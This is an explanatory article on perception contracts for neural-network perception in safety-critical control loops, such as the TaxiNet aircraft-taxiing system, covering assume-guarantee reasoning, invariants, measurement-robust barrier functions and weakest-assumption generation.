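# Perception contracts and assume-guarantee reasoning for learned components

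## Learned perception, control loops and contracts

A perception contract is a formal statement of the errors that a learned perception module may make without endangering the system that depends on it. The module usually contains a deep neural network, a program trained on examples instead of written as explicit rules. The module turns camera images into a few numbers, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and control software uses them to steer or brake. Engineers know how to prove control software safe when its measurements have known error bounds, but neural networks come without such bounds. With a perception contract, the engineer first works out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate, and then gathers evidence that the network makes no others.

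Perception contracts belong to formal verification, a branch of computer science that tries to prove that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model covers, whereas testing can only sample cases. They are based on assume-guarantee contracts, which come from early 1980s work on programs that run in parallel.

### The control loop and TaxiNet

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey of the field, divide a camera-guided vehicle into four parts. A sensor produces an image of the surroundings. The perception module turns the image into an estimate of the vehicle's state, the controller computes a command from the estimate, and the dynamics, meaning the physics of the vehicle, determine how the state changes under that command. The camera then records the new state and the cycle repeats. Hsieh, Misailovic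 and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, write each part as a function and chain the four together:

x′ = f(x, g(h(s(x, e))))

The innermost function in the formula is the sensor s, which makes an image from the true state x and the surrounding conditions e, such as lighting and road surface. The perception module h turns that image into an estimate, the controller g turns the estimate into a command, and the dynamics f give the next state x′. The system is a closed loop because each estimate influences what the camera records next. The effect of an error therefore depends on the errors before and after it. An error in one frame may do no harm if the next estimate is right, but an error that persists in one direction can keep the vehicle permanently off its intended path.

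Much therefore depends on how a model treats e. Hsieh and colleagues hold it fixed for a whole run, so a foggy run stays foggy. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) instead draws a value at every step from an unknown probability distribution. If those draws are independent, long spells of bad conditions become rare, even though real fog tends to persist from one step to the next.

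The usual test case in this literature is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for the Assured Autonomy project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system works. A forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing supplies images to a neural network. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

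The network exists in several versions. The one that Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analyse has 24 layers. A taxiing network of the same kind in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has more than two million adjustable parameters. Păsăreanu and colleagues took two safety limits from their industrial partner. The cross-track error must never exceed 8 metres, because beyond that the aircraft has left the taxiway, and the heading error must never exceed 35 degrees, because the aircraft would be hard to manoeuvre from such an angle. (Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues a much tighter tracking requirement of 1.5 metres.)

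Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, put numbers on the loop for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. Their controller sets the steering angle φ from the estimated cross-track position p, in metres, and the estimated heading error θ, in degrees:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

In their model, the aircraft drifts sideways at a speed of v sin θ and its heading changes at a rate of (v/L) tan φ, where v is the taxi speed and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres. Suppose the aircraft is rolling parallel to the centreline at p = 2. A correct estimate gives a steering angle of about −1.5 degrees, and the nose starts turning towards the line at about 1.5 degrees per second. If the network outputs 3 instead of 2, the aircraft turns towards the line a little more sharply. If it outputs −2, which places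 the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, the controller steers towards the edge of the taxiway. The harm an error causes therefore depends on its size, its direction and the aircraft's position.

Fremont and colleagues tested whether TaxiNet's failures came from its perception network or its controller. They took simulated runs in which the aircraft had strayed from the centreline and repeated them with the actual cross-track and heading errors in place of the network's estimates. Every repeated run met the requirement, so the controller was adequate in those runs and the network's mistaken estimates had caused the failures.

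### The missing specification

Verifying the network requires a formal statement of what it should do. For the aircraft as a whole, the statement is short: the cross-track error stays within 8 metres. For the network, it would have to be something like "given an image of an aircraft 2 metres left of the line, the output is close to 2 metres left". The condition on the output is simple arithmetic, but the condition on the image can't be formalised in the same way. The input is an array of pixel values, and no formula picks out the arrays that show an aircraft 2 metres left of a line, in sunshine or drizzle, with tyre marks on the ground and the aircraft's own shadow in the frame. Hsieh and colleagues make the same point about cars. Anyone can state what a lane-keeping system must do, but a "lane" is hard to define by thresholds on pixel intensity.

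This gap matters because a network verifier needs a region of possible inputs and a region of forbidden outputs. It determines whether any input in the first region leads to an output in the second. When the inputs are physical quantities, the user writes down their ranges. Katz and colleagues observe that for the taxiing problem, the user would have to define all the images that look like a runway.

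The number of inputs in an image makes verification harder still. Katz and colleagues shrink each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, but that still leaves 128 inputs, compared with two for a controller that receives the state directly. The closed-loop methods they build on divide the input space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing two state variables into 100 intervals each gives 10,000 cells, whereas dividing 128 pixels into just dark and light gives 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. Verifiers have since improved, but even a faster one still requires an input region. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reports progress on larger networks but still lists the difficulty of defining safety over images among the main obstacles.

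A verifier can check local robustness without a definition of "runway". The user supplies one image, and the tool proves that the output changes little as long as the pixels change little. Katz and colleagues object that this covers noise but misses meaningful changes, such as different lighting or skid marks. Robustness also only keeps the output near its value on the original image, and that value may be wrong.

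### Assumptions and guarantees

Even if nobody can specify the network in terms of its inputs, it is still possible to reason about the rest of the system, provided there is a sound way to prove properties of one component while leaving another unspecified. Computer scientists needed such a method for parallel programs. Tony Hoare's older method describes a program by a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition holds when the program starts, the postcondition holds when it finishes. This suits a program that runs alone and stops, but not programs that run indefinitely while others send them messages or alter their data.

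Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each message-passing process with a pair of assertions. Hannemann and Bredereke (2004), in their lecture notes *Assumption-Commitment-based Reasoning*, illustrate the method with a process that receives numbers on two channels and sends out their sums. The sums aren't guaranteed to be even in general, but they always are if every incoming number is odd. The process can violate this commitment only after its environment has violated the assumption.

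In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), Jones extended the approach to programs that share memory. A "rely-condition" states what a program may assume about interference, and a "guarantee-condition" states what interference it may cause. Earlier methods proved each finished component correct separately before checking that the proofs were compatible, so the final check could reveal a false assumption after months of work had been based on it. Jones wanted each stage of development to need only the specifications it inherited. In *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1984), Pnueli expressed these pairs of conditions in temporal logic, a notation for what holds always or eventually. According to the history in Filippidis and Murray's *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*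 (2015), the word "contract" came from Bertrand Meyer's "design by contract" for software libraries, and researchers later applied it to systems with physical parts.

An assume-guarantee contract is thus a pair (A, G): the component guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy A. If A fails, the contract promises nothing. To combine components one needs a proof rule, and the simplest, with M1 and M2 as the two components, is this:

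If M1 is safe under assumption A, and M2 satisfies A, then M1 with M2 is safe.

Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the rule to TaxiNet by splitting the loop in two. M1 is the controller and the dynamics, M2 is the camera and the perception module, and A is a condition on M2's estimates. The first premise involves only conventional components, so it can be checked with a model checker, a program that explores every state of a finite model. They first confirmed that M1 is safe when every estimate is perfect, then used an algorithm to derive the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on perception that keeps M1 safe. The rule moves all the difficulty into the second premise without reducing it. They call this premise infeasible to check formally because the network is too complex and the camera and outside conditions are hard to model mathematically.

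### Invariants and reachable sets

Proving M1 safe requires showing that no run of any length reaches an unsafe state. One way is to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from given starting states, and check that it contains no unsafe ones. The exact set can rarely be computed, so Katz and colleagues divide the range of positions and headings into small cells, find the steering commands possible in each, and mark every cell the aircraft might enter next. The marked region overestimates the reachable set, so the aircraft is safe if the region contains no unsafe cell. If it does contain one, the analysis is inconclusive, because the aircraft might never enter that cell.

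The other way is to find an invariant, a condition on the system's states. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, set out what a proof by this method requires: every starting state satisfies the condition, any step from a state that satisfies it leads to another that does, and the condition implies safety. This method is attractive because the proof only has to examine single steps. The states that satisfy an invariant include every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones.

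The safety limit itself is seldom an invariant. With a limit of 8 metres from the centreline, an aircraft 7.9 metres out, moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 30 degrees outwards, drifts sideways at 2.5 metres per second. It crosses the limit 0.04 seconds later, before steering can do much to prevent it. A usable invariant for TaxiNet has to constrain position and heading together, so that it rules out an aircraft near the edge pointing steeply outwards.

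### Conformance and correctness

The perception contract came out of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Hsieh and colleagues had most of the substance in 2021 under the name "abstraction": a function that assigns a set of possible estimates to each true state and that can stand in for camera and network in a safety proof. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, introduced the present term and a theory to go with it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a compact definition. Let R be an invariant that contains only safe states, let E be a range of surrounding conditions, and let M(x) be the set of estimates allowed when the true state is x. In the notation of the loop, M is a perception contract if it meets two obligations:

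- Conformance: for every state x in R and all conditions e in E, the estimate h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) lies in R.

Safety follows by induction. The aircraft starts in R, so conformance guarantees that its first estimate is allowed. Correctness then guarantees that the next state is also in R, and the same argument applies at every later step.

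This reasoning looks circular, because the network has to conform only while the aircraft is in R, and the aircraft stays in R only because the network conforms. Circular reasoning can make a proof invalid. Filippidis and Murray give the example of Alice, who promises to do a at some time after she sees b, and Bob, who promises to do b at some time after he sees a. Both keep their promises if neither ever acts. The perception contract avoids this problem because each obligation concerns a single step, so every conclusion rests on a fact about an earlier moment. Restricting the contract to R also means that nobody has to show that TaxiNet works on images from an aircraft that is already on the grass.

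The set M(x) may differ from state to state. Astorga and colleagues point out that a car centered in its lane and aligned with the road can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. Engineers can work backwards from the safety requirement to calculate the permitted errors. The crudest contract sets one error bound for all states, which Mitra and colleagues consider workable where conditions hardly vary but too restrictive elsewhere.

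The correctness condition involves only the controller, the dynamics and M, not the images or the network, so established tools can check it. Hsieh and colleagues, for instance, use CBMC, a program-analysis tool. However, the proof depends on how well the model f represents the real system. The safety theorem of Astorga and colleagues requires both conformance and a model of the environment that covers everything the real environment can do.

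Conformance is the step that involves the network, but Mitra and colleagues stress that a network verifier cannot check it alone. A verifier relates a network's output to its input, whereas conformance relates the output to the ground truth, which the network never receives. The image doesn't always determine the ground truth either. The same survey describes work on simulated cameras that groups together positions from which the camera captures identical images, so one image can correspond to several true states. A verifier can be used only with an image model, a mathematical or learned stand-in for the camera and scene, and its result then applies to the images of that model. Otherwise, the evidence comes from running the network on images whose ground truth is known and checking whether each estimate falls within the contract. Simulators provide this ground truth easily, but obtaining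 it on real roads and runways takes specially instrumented experiments.

Mitra and colleagues describe an earlier approach, from a 2018 white paper, that looked for regions of the input space where a perception network behaved predictably, used the verifier Reluplex to prove input-output properties for those regions, and took the proven properties as the network's contract. The network was certain to meet that contract, but meeting it did not necessarily make the system safe. A perception contract is sufficient for safety by construction, but Astorga and colleagues, like Hsieh and colleagues before them, rely on testing to assess whether a given network meets it.

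## Working back from a safety requirement to the perception error it permits

To derive a perception contract, an engineer starts from the states the system must stay in and works out which estimates would keep it there. If there are finitely many states, an algorithm can do this by exhaustive search. Positions and headings vary continuously, so the engineer has to use algebra, a constraint solver or control theory instead.

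A one-dimensional example shows the whole calculation. A vehicle must stay within 1 metre of a line. Its true position is x, measured from the line and positive on the left. The perception module outputs x + e, where e is the error, and at every step the controller corrects half of the distance it receives. Wind or an uneven surface adds a sideways push w of at most 0.2 metres in either direction. The next position is

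x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) + w = 0.5x − 0.5e + w

With perfect perception, e is zero. If the vehicle starts anywhere between −1 and 1, its next position is then at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 metres from the line, so the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant, with 0.3 metres to spare. An error e shifts the next position by half its size, so the vehicle stays inside the interval from every starting position in it as long as 0.5 + 0.5|e| + 0.2 ≤ 1, which gives |e| ≤ 0.6.

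No larger bound works for all positions. Suppose the error is −0.7 at every step, so the vehicle always appears further right than it is, and the push is always 0.2 to the left. Starting on the line, the vehicle moves to 0.55, 0.825, 0.963 and then 1.03, which is outside the limit.

The bound of 0.6 is needed only at the edges, however. On the line itself, where x = 0, the condition is 0.5|e| + 0.2 ≤ 1, and any error up to 1.6 metres is harmless. At the left edge the direction of the error matters. An estimate that is too low makes the controller correct too little, and 0.6 metres is the most the vehicle can tolerate. An estimate that is too high makes it steer harder towards the line, which does no harm until the vehicle overshoots the opposite edge, at an error of more than 2.6 metres. For a general position the permitted errors are

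x − 1.6 ≤ e ≤ x + 1.6

| True position x | Permitted error e | Permitted estimate x + e |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (right edge) | −2.6 to 0.6 | −3.6 to −0.4 |
| 0 (on the line) | −1.6 to 1.6 | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| 0.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | −0.6 to 2.6 |
| 1 (left edge) | −0.6 to 2.6 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

The range of permitted errors is 3.2 metres wide everywhere, but it is centred on zero only when the vehicle is on the line. In the run with a constant error of −0.7, the first three estimates satisfy the contract. The fourth, made when the vehicle is at 0.963, violates it because the lower limit there is −0.637. The vehicle leaves the interval on the next step.

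### Estimates that preserve an invariant

Astorga and colleagues give this calculation a general form. In each round of their model, the environment changes the state of the world, including the quantities that the perception module estimates, and the controller responds with a command. They first prove an invariant assuming that the controller receives the ground truth. They then say that an estimate preserves the invariant in a given state if the command the controller issues from that estimate leaves the invariant true. The invariant still refers to the vehicle's actual position, and only the controller uses the estimate.

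A perception contract may admit only estimates that preserve the invariant. This is the correctness obligation again, extended to controllers with memory and to environments with variables that the contract does not mention. Write C(p, q) for the contract, with p the ground truth and q the estimate. Let l stand for everything else about the environment and s for the controller's internal state. In slightly simplified notation, a constraint solver has to confirm the following for all values of the variables:

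If C(p, q) and Inv(p, l, s) hold, and the controller in state s responds to q with command u and moves to state s′, then Inv(p, l, s′, u) holds.

The estimate q appears in the invariant only as part of the controller's move. In the line example, a pair (p, q) passes exactly when q is between 2p − 1.6 and 2p + 1.6.

Their main theorem states that the real system is safe if the invariant implies safety, the network conforms to C in every state the real system can reach, and the model of the environment can match every move of the real environment, with the same values for the quantities the perception module estimates.

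The proof is again an induction, this time over the turns. When the environment moves, the proof under perfect perception still applies, because the model can match the move and perception plays no part in it. When the controller moves, that proof no longer applies, because it assumed the controller had the correct values. The contract supplies the missing step by guaranteeing that the resulting command preserves the invariant even if the estimate is wrong. The engineer can therefore keep the original safety proof and redo only the part about the controller's response.

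A contract mentions only the ground truth and the estimate, while the effect of a command may also depend on variables that the contract leaves out, such as speed or the wetness of the road. The solver's condition must hold for every value of these hidden variables. To see what this costs, suppose that a faster vehicle moves further sideways for the same steering command, so that it corrects a fraction k of the estimated distance at each step instead of always half. At the left edge, a slow vehicle with k = 0.4 tolerates errors from −0.5 to 3.5. A fast one with k = 0.8 tolerates errors from −0.75 to 1.25. The slow vehicle is the more vulnerable to estimates that are too low, because it returns to the line slowly, and the fast one is the more vulnerable to estimates that are too high, because it overshoots. A contract that covers both can permit only −0.5 to 1.25, which is narrower than the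 range for either speed. (If the vehicle measures its speed reliably, an engineer could make speed one of the contract's variables and recover the wider ranges.)

Astorga and colleagues found a case like this in simulation. Their vehicle, a small electric car, detected lanes with a neural network called LaneNet. The car was in the rightmost of three lanes, near the middle lane and pointing towards it, but the network detected only two lanes. The estimate placed the car in the left one of these two, so the controller held its course instead of steering right. This response preserved the invariant at low speed but violated it at higher speed. Checking the car's actual motion at low speed would not have revealed the error in the estimate, whereas the contract rejects the estimate at any speed.

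### Invariants that leave room for error

The permitted error also depends on which invariant the engineer chose, and the best invariant for a proof under perfect perception may be the worst one for a contract. In the example of the line, any interval from −r to r with r at least 0.4 is an invariant under perfect perception. Repeating the calculation for this interval gives |e| ≤ r − 0.4. The widest safe interval, with r = 1, permits the error of 0.6 found above. Choosing r = 0.4 bounds the vehicle's position most tightly but permits no perception error.

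The same difficulty arose in the lane-keeping study. A natural invariant for a lane-keeping car is that every step brings it closer to the centre line. The controller can achieve this with perfect perception but not with a real network, because the network may estimate that a car slightly right of the centre is slightly left of it, and the controller then steers the car further right. The line example has the same problem if the push w is zero and x must never grow in size. At x = 0.1 the permitted errors run from −0.1 to 0.3, and at x = 0 only a perfect estimate is acceptable.

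Such a small swerve near the centre is no danger to a car whose lane is 4 metres wide. Astorga and colleagues therefore relax the invariant. They measure the car's deviation by V = √(d² + ψ²), where d is the cross-track error in metres and ψ the heading error in radians, and require that

V′ ≤ max(V, ρ)

Here V′ is the deviation after the step and ρ is a threshold. With ρ = 0 the deviation may never grow, while with ρ = 1 it may grow as long as it stays at or below 1. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the centre line and within 15 degrees of its direction, so V is at most 1.23 at the start and can never exceed that value afterwards. The car therefore stays at least 0.77 metres short of the lane boundary under either version, so setting ρ = 1 doesn't weaken the safety guarantee. It also makes the contract easier to meet. All of LaneNet's sampled estimates preserved the invariant in 30 of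 40 regions of position and heading, up from 22 with ρ = 0.

The most permissive contract contains every pair that preserves the invariant. Astorga and colleagues warn that this set can be too complicated to express in a reasonable logic, since it depends on the nonlinear behaviour of both the controller and the vehicle. They instead learn simpler contracts from images, each a subset of the most permissive one.

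### Staying where the network is accurate

Control theorists usually work in the other direction, starting from a given bound on the measurement error and designing a controller that tolerates it. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to cameras. They treat the camera and the learned perception map together as a "virtual sensor" that reports part of the state with some error. Their method requires known, linear dynamics, but it doesn't require a model of how the camera turns states into images.

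Their error bound is partly measured and partly assumed. Let R be the largest error on the training images, and let S be a limit on how fast the error can grow as the vehicle moves away from a training state. At a distance δ from the nearest training state, the error is then at most R + Sδ, provided that δ is within the radius where S is valid. To estimate S, they collect a second set of images at closely spaced states around each training state, take the steepest growth they observe, and add a margin for what may happen between the samples. The size of this margin depends on how smooth they assume the error to be.

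Such a bound is useful only if the vehicle stays near the training states, and whether it does depends on the errors. The controller design has to close this circle. Let D be the largest distance from the training states that the vehicle would reach with perfect measurements, and let G be the controller's sensitivity, meaning the largest displacement that perception errors of size 1 can cause. If E is the largest error during the run, two inequalities hold:

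δ ≤ D + G·E and E ≤ R + S·δ

Substituting the first into the second gives

E ≤ (R + S·D) / (1 − S·G)

as long as S·G is less than 1 and the resulting distance is within the valid radius. (The printed theorem has D where this substitution gives S·D.) With R = 0.1, S = 0.5, D = 0.2 and G = 1, for example, the error never exceeds 0.4 and the vehicle stays within 0.6 of its training states. If S·G reaches 1, each error can cause a displacement that leads to an equal or larger error, and the argument yields no bound.

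S is a property of the network, but the designer can lower G by choosing a controller that responds weakly to its measurements. Such a controller also follows its intended path less closely. Dean and colleagues add the limit on G as a constraint when they compute the controller. Worst-case conditions of this kind are often stricter than necessary, but Dean and colleagues show that theirs can't be loosened for one class of systems. When the condition fails for these systems, they construct an error that grows no faster than S and prevents the vehicle from settling at its target.

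They tested the method on synthetic images of a moving circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. For the driving task, they used both a convolutional neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a conventional program that matches visual features against a database of about 200 images. Controllers designed with the constraint kept the system near the training data. Standard controllers, which assume that measurement error doesn't depend on the vehicle's position, drove the system away from the data until perception failed.

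In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020), Dean and Recht simplify the error model by using a single error bound for the learned map throughout a limited region and designing the controller to keep the vehicle in that region. Astorga and colleagues do something similar for a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. Their safety requirement limits the robot's heading error to 30 degrees because at larger angles the camera faces the crops and the network fails. In these designs, the safety requirement has to include staying where the camera is useful.

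### Barrier functions with an error margin

The linear model rules out many vehicles and robots. For nonlinear systems, a common tool is the control barrier function, a function B(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller keeps the system safe by limiting how fast B may fall. The rate at which B changes has two parts: a(x), which comes from the system's own motion, and c(x)u, which comes from the command u. The condition on the command is

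a(x) + c(x)u + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, B may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system can't cross. In practice a "safety filter" takes the command of an ordinary controller and replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

The filter needs x, and a vehicle that relies on a camera has only an estimate y. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract a margin for the error. If the distance between x and y is at most ε, the condition becomes

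a(y) + c(y)u + α(B(y)) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ 0

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the Lipschitz constants of a, α(B) and c respectively, which limit how fast each function can change with the state. Replacing the estimate y with the true state x can lower the first three terms by at most the margin, so a command that passes the test at y also satisfies the original condition at x. The margin grows with the size of the command because a command's effect depends on the state, and an error in the state matters more when the command is strong.

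For example, a vehicle at position x moves at speed u towards an edge at x = 1, which it must not pass. With B(x) = 1 − x and α(B) = B, the original condition is u ≤ 1 − x, so the vehicle has to slow down as it approaches the edge. With an estimate y whose error is at most ε, the condition becomes u ≤ 1 − y − ε. If the estimate is 0.5 and the error may be as large as 0.2, the speed limit falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which is the limit at x = 0.7, the closest to the edge that the vehicle could be.

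Dean, Taylor and colleagues also run the calculation in reverse and ask how much error a given barrier function can tolerate. A sufficient condition is that at every safe state x the error be smaller than the larger of two numbers:

‖c(x)‖ / (2L₃) and (a(x) + α(B(x))) / (2(L₁ + L₂))

The first number is large where commands strongly affect B, so that the controller can overcome the uncertainty. The second is large where the system would remain safe without any command. The factor of 2 appears because the engineer checks the condition at the true state, while the filter evaluates it at an estimate that may be some distance away. The resulting perception requirement varies with the state, much like the permitted errors in the example of the line, but it limits only the size of the error, not its direction. It may also allow too much error, because the theorem places no limit on the size of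 u, while real motors and brakes have limits.

This requirement indicates where to collect training images. For a simple type of regression that averages nearby examples, having more training examples around a state reduces the error there. States that tolerate little error therefore need more examples, and the paper derives the minimum number for each. It does not derive these minimums for deep neural networks. Learning theory mostly bounds average errors, as the authors point out, but a safety proof needs a bound at every state.

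They tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle within limits. When they shifted the measured pitch by a constant 0.2, the standard filter let the Segway leave its safe set and the filter with the margin did not. They got the same outcome when they estimated the pitch from a virtual camera with a model trained on 800 images. However, the largest error in the camera run with the margin was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 they had designed the filter for, so their theorem did not strictly cover that run. They had also estimated the Lipschitz constants by sampling a grid of states. The theory assumes that each image determines the state uniquely, which is not always true of real cameras.

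### When no suitable barrier function exists

A barrier function that works under perfect perception may fail once the filter subtracts the margin, because no command satisfies the stricter condition. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) note that valid functions become harder to find as the error grows and sometimes don't exist. As a practical remedy, Dean, Taylor and colleagues had already suggested letting the filter violate the condition slightly at a high penalty, but the filter then no longer guarantees safety.

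*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a different margin, which has two adjustable parameters and does not require an error bound in advance. The original safe set remains invariant if the errors are small enough. Larger parameter values strengthen the guarantee but make the commands fluctuate sharply when the state changes slightly. Rober and colleagues object that fixed parameters do not adapt to the actual error, so a large error can still lead to a violation.

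Another approach is to look for a command that is safe for every state consistent with the estimate. This can be overcautious around obstacles. If a robot is heading straight for a pillar and its position is uncertain, it may need to turn left from some of its possible positions and right from others, so no single command works for all of them. Rober and colleagues compromise by taking the worst case over all possible states for the system's own motion but evaluating the command's effect only at the estimate. After the filter chooses a command, a separate check determines whether it is safe for all the possible states. They also trained a neural network to supply the margin. This version has no formal guarantee, but it guided a four-legged robot through an obstacle field despite position errors that made the robot collide when it used a standard filter.

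In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) do not use barrier functions. They fix the controller and assume that the perception error is always the most harmful one within a given bound. For each starting state, their method computes how close the system would come to failure under the worst sequence of errors, and the state is safe if the system would never fail. For simple controllers, such as the linear one that Katz and colleagues used for taxiing, the method calculates the worst error exactly and, if the system is unsafe, also produces an error sequence that makes it fail. An engineer could repeat the analysis with increasing bounds to find the greatest error the system tolerates.

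All of these methods except *Safety Under State Uncertainty* need someone to supply the error bound. Rober and colleagues assume that it is known, and suggest getting it from known properties of the estimator or from a verification tool. Lin and colleagues remark that one can always choose a bound large enough to include every error that will occur in use, though this makes the analysis more pessimistic. That is true in principle, but the engineer still has to find out how large the bound must be. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), which deals with measurements unlike those in the training data, describes the guarantee of measurement-robust barrier functions as one for static, bounded errors. A bound measured in clear weather, for example, may not hold in fog.

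### Planning a route through accurate perception

If the error varies from place to place, a vehicle can sometimes avoid the places where it is large. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds this avoidance into the controller. It uses DINOv2, a pretrained general-purpose vision network, to reduce each camera image to a few numbers that carry the information needed for control. It then fits a smooth function that gives an upper bound on the error in these numbers at each state. It computes the planned path and feedback rule together, using the same mathematical framework as Dean, Matni and colleagues but for nonlinear dynamics.

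The method calculates a "tube" around the planned path, containing every state the vehicle could reach given the error limits along the way. The tube must stay clear of all obstacles. It widens where perception is poor, so a plan through such a place may no longer fit between the obstacles. The optimiser also favours plans with a narrow tube, even if they require a detour. In the derivations above, the engineer fixes the region in which the system operates and works out how accurate perception must be there, whereas Leeman and colleagues let the accuracy of perception influence where the system goes.

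In one experiment, a simulated car had to cross a car park using an overhead camera, with an almost opaque patch covering the middle of the camera's view. The new method planned a path around the patch, while a comparison method that planned as if perception were perfect drove through it. Over 750 runs, the new method broke a constraint in 1.6%, compared with 6.5% for the comparison method and 56% for a third method that planned for good views but left no safety margin around its plan. In a separate test in an office, a real wheeled robot stayed within its calculated tube in all three runs.

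The method is proven to prevent constraint violations over the planning horizon if the error limit and the other modelling bounds hold and the plan satisfies the tightened constraints. The roughly 12 violations in the 750 runs mean that at least one of these conditions sometimes failed. The error limit is an obvious candidate because Leeman and colleagues fit it to measured errors using an optimisation that may leave some outliers above the limit. They then tested the limit at 500 randomly chosen states. It covered the actual error at 91.4% of these states with 50 calibration images and at 99% with 500. Using 1,500 images did not improve coverage further.

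They describe the limit as most reliable near the states where the calibration images were taken. A new environment would require refitting it, although the vision network and the method could stay the same. They chose this kind of fit because bounds with a full guarantee, such as those from neural network verifiers, tend to be so cautious that they leave the planner little room. They also mention conformal prediction, a statistical method, as a way to attach a stated probability to the limit.

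## Computing the weakest assumption in a finite model

To derive a contract for a continuous system, an engineer must find a suitable invariant or barrier function. If the engineer instead divides positions and headings into finitely many cells, a program can find the permitted estimates by exhaustive search. Păsăreanu and colleagues do this for TaxiNet without running the network or using any images. Their program takes a model of the controller and the aircraft, along with the two safety limits, and returns all the sequences of estimates that keep the modelled aircraft within those limits.

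### Labelled transition systems

They describe each component as a labelled transition system, which has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of visible actions, called its alphabet. Each transition between states carries the name of a visible action or the symbol τ, which stands for an internal step that other components can't observe. A trace is a sequence of visible actions that the system can perform from its initial state. When two systems M and N run in parallel, written M ‖ N, they perform their shared actions together and all others independently.

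In the taxiing model, two alternating kinds of action connect the perception module to the rest of the system. An "actual" gives the aircraft's true position and heading after each move, and an "estimate" gives the network's output.

Let M be the controller and the aircraft, P the safety property, and Σ the set of actions that the assumption may mention. The weakest assumption is a transition system A with alphabet Σ such that, for every component N that could take the place of the camera and network,

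M ‖ N satisfies P if and only if N satisfies A.

M's actions outside Σ count as internal. The "if" direction means that A is sufficient for safety, and the "only if" direction means that A is the weakest such condition, because any network that violates A produces at least one unsafe run in the model.

### The algorithm

The method comes from work on the software of an experimental Mars rover. In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer objected that an ordinary model checker rejects a component if even one environment can make it fail. Their program determines whether the component is safe in every environment, in none, or in exactly those that satisfy an assumption, which it constructs. They compare the search to a game in which the component tries to reach an error and the environment tries to prevent it. The assumption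 contains all of the environment's winning strategies. For TaxiNet, the camera and network play the role of the environment.

The version for perception has five steps:

1. Add an error state. The program combines M with a copy of the property in which every forbidden action leads to an error state. It then replaces all actions outside Σ with τ.
2. Propagate errors backwards. If the system can get from some state to the error through internal steps alone, the network has no further chance to prevent it, so the program marks that state as an error too. Păsăreanu and colleagues extend this to steps that carry an actual, because a network can't refuse to let the aircraft be where it is. The last estimate before the failure is then always the action to forbid.
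3. Make the result deterministic. With some actions hidden, the same trace may lead to several states. The program merges these into one, and if any of them is an error, the merged state is an error. A trace that only might end badly is thus forbidden.
4. Complete it. Some actions have no transition in a given state because M never gets into that situation. The program directs them to a "sink" state in which everything is allowed.
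5. Remove the error state and every transition into it. The remaining system is the assumption.

### TaxiNet on a grid of nine cells

The coarsest taxiing model divides the aircraft's position into three bands. The centre band extends 2.7 metres to either side of the centreline, and the left and right bands extend from there to 8 metres. The model also divides the heading into three ranges. The middle range is roughly within 11.7 degrees of straight ahead, and the left and right ranges extend from there to the limit of 35 degrees. The aircraft starts in the centre band, pointing ahead.

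The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. It goes straight if the estimate is "centre, ahead" or places the aircraft in an outer band but pointing back towards the centre. It turns right if the estimate is "left, ahead", "left, pointing left" or "centre, pointing left", and it turns left in the mirror-image cases.

In the aircraft model, turning while pointing ahead moves the aircraft one band in the direction of the turn and leaves it pointing that way. If its heading is already slanted, going straight moves it one band in the direction it points, and turning back straightens it without changing its band. The model reaches an error if the aircraft would move outward from an outer band or if it turns further in the direction it already points.

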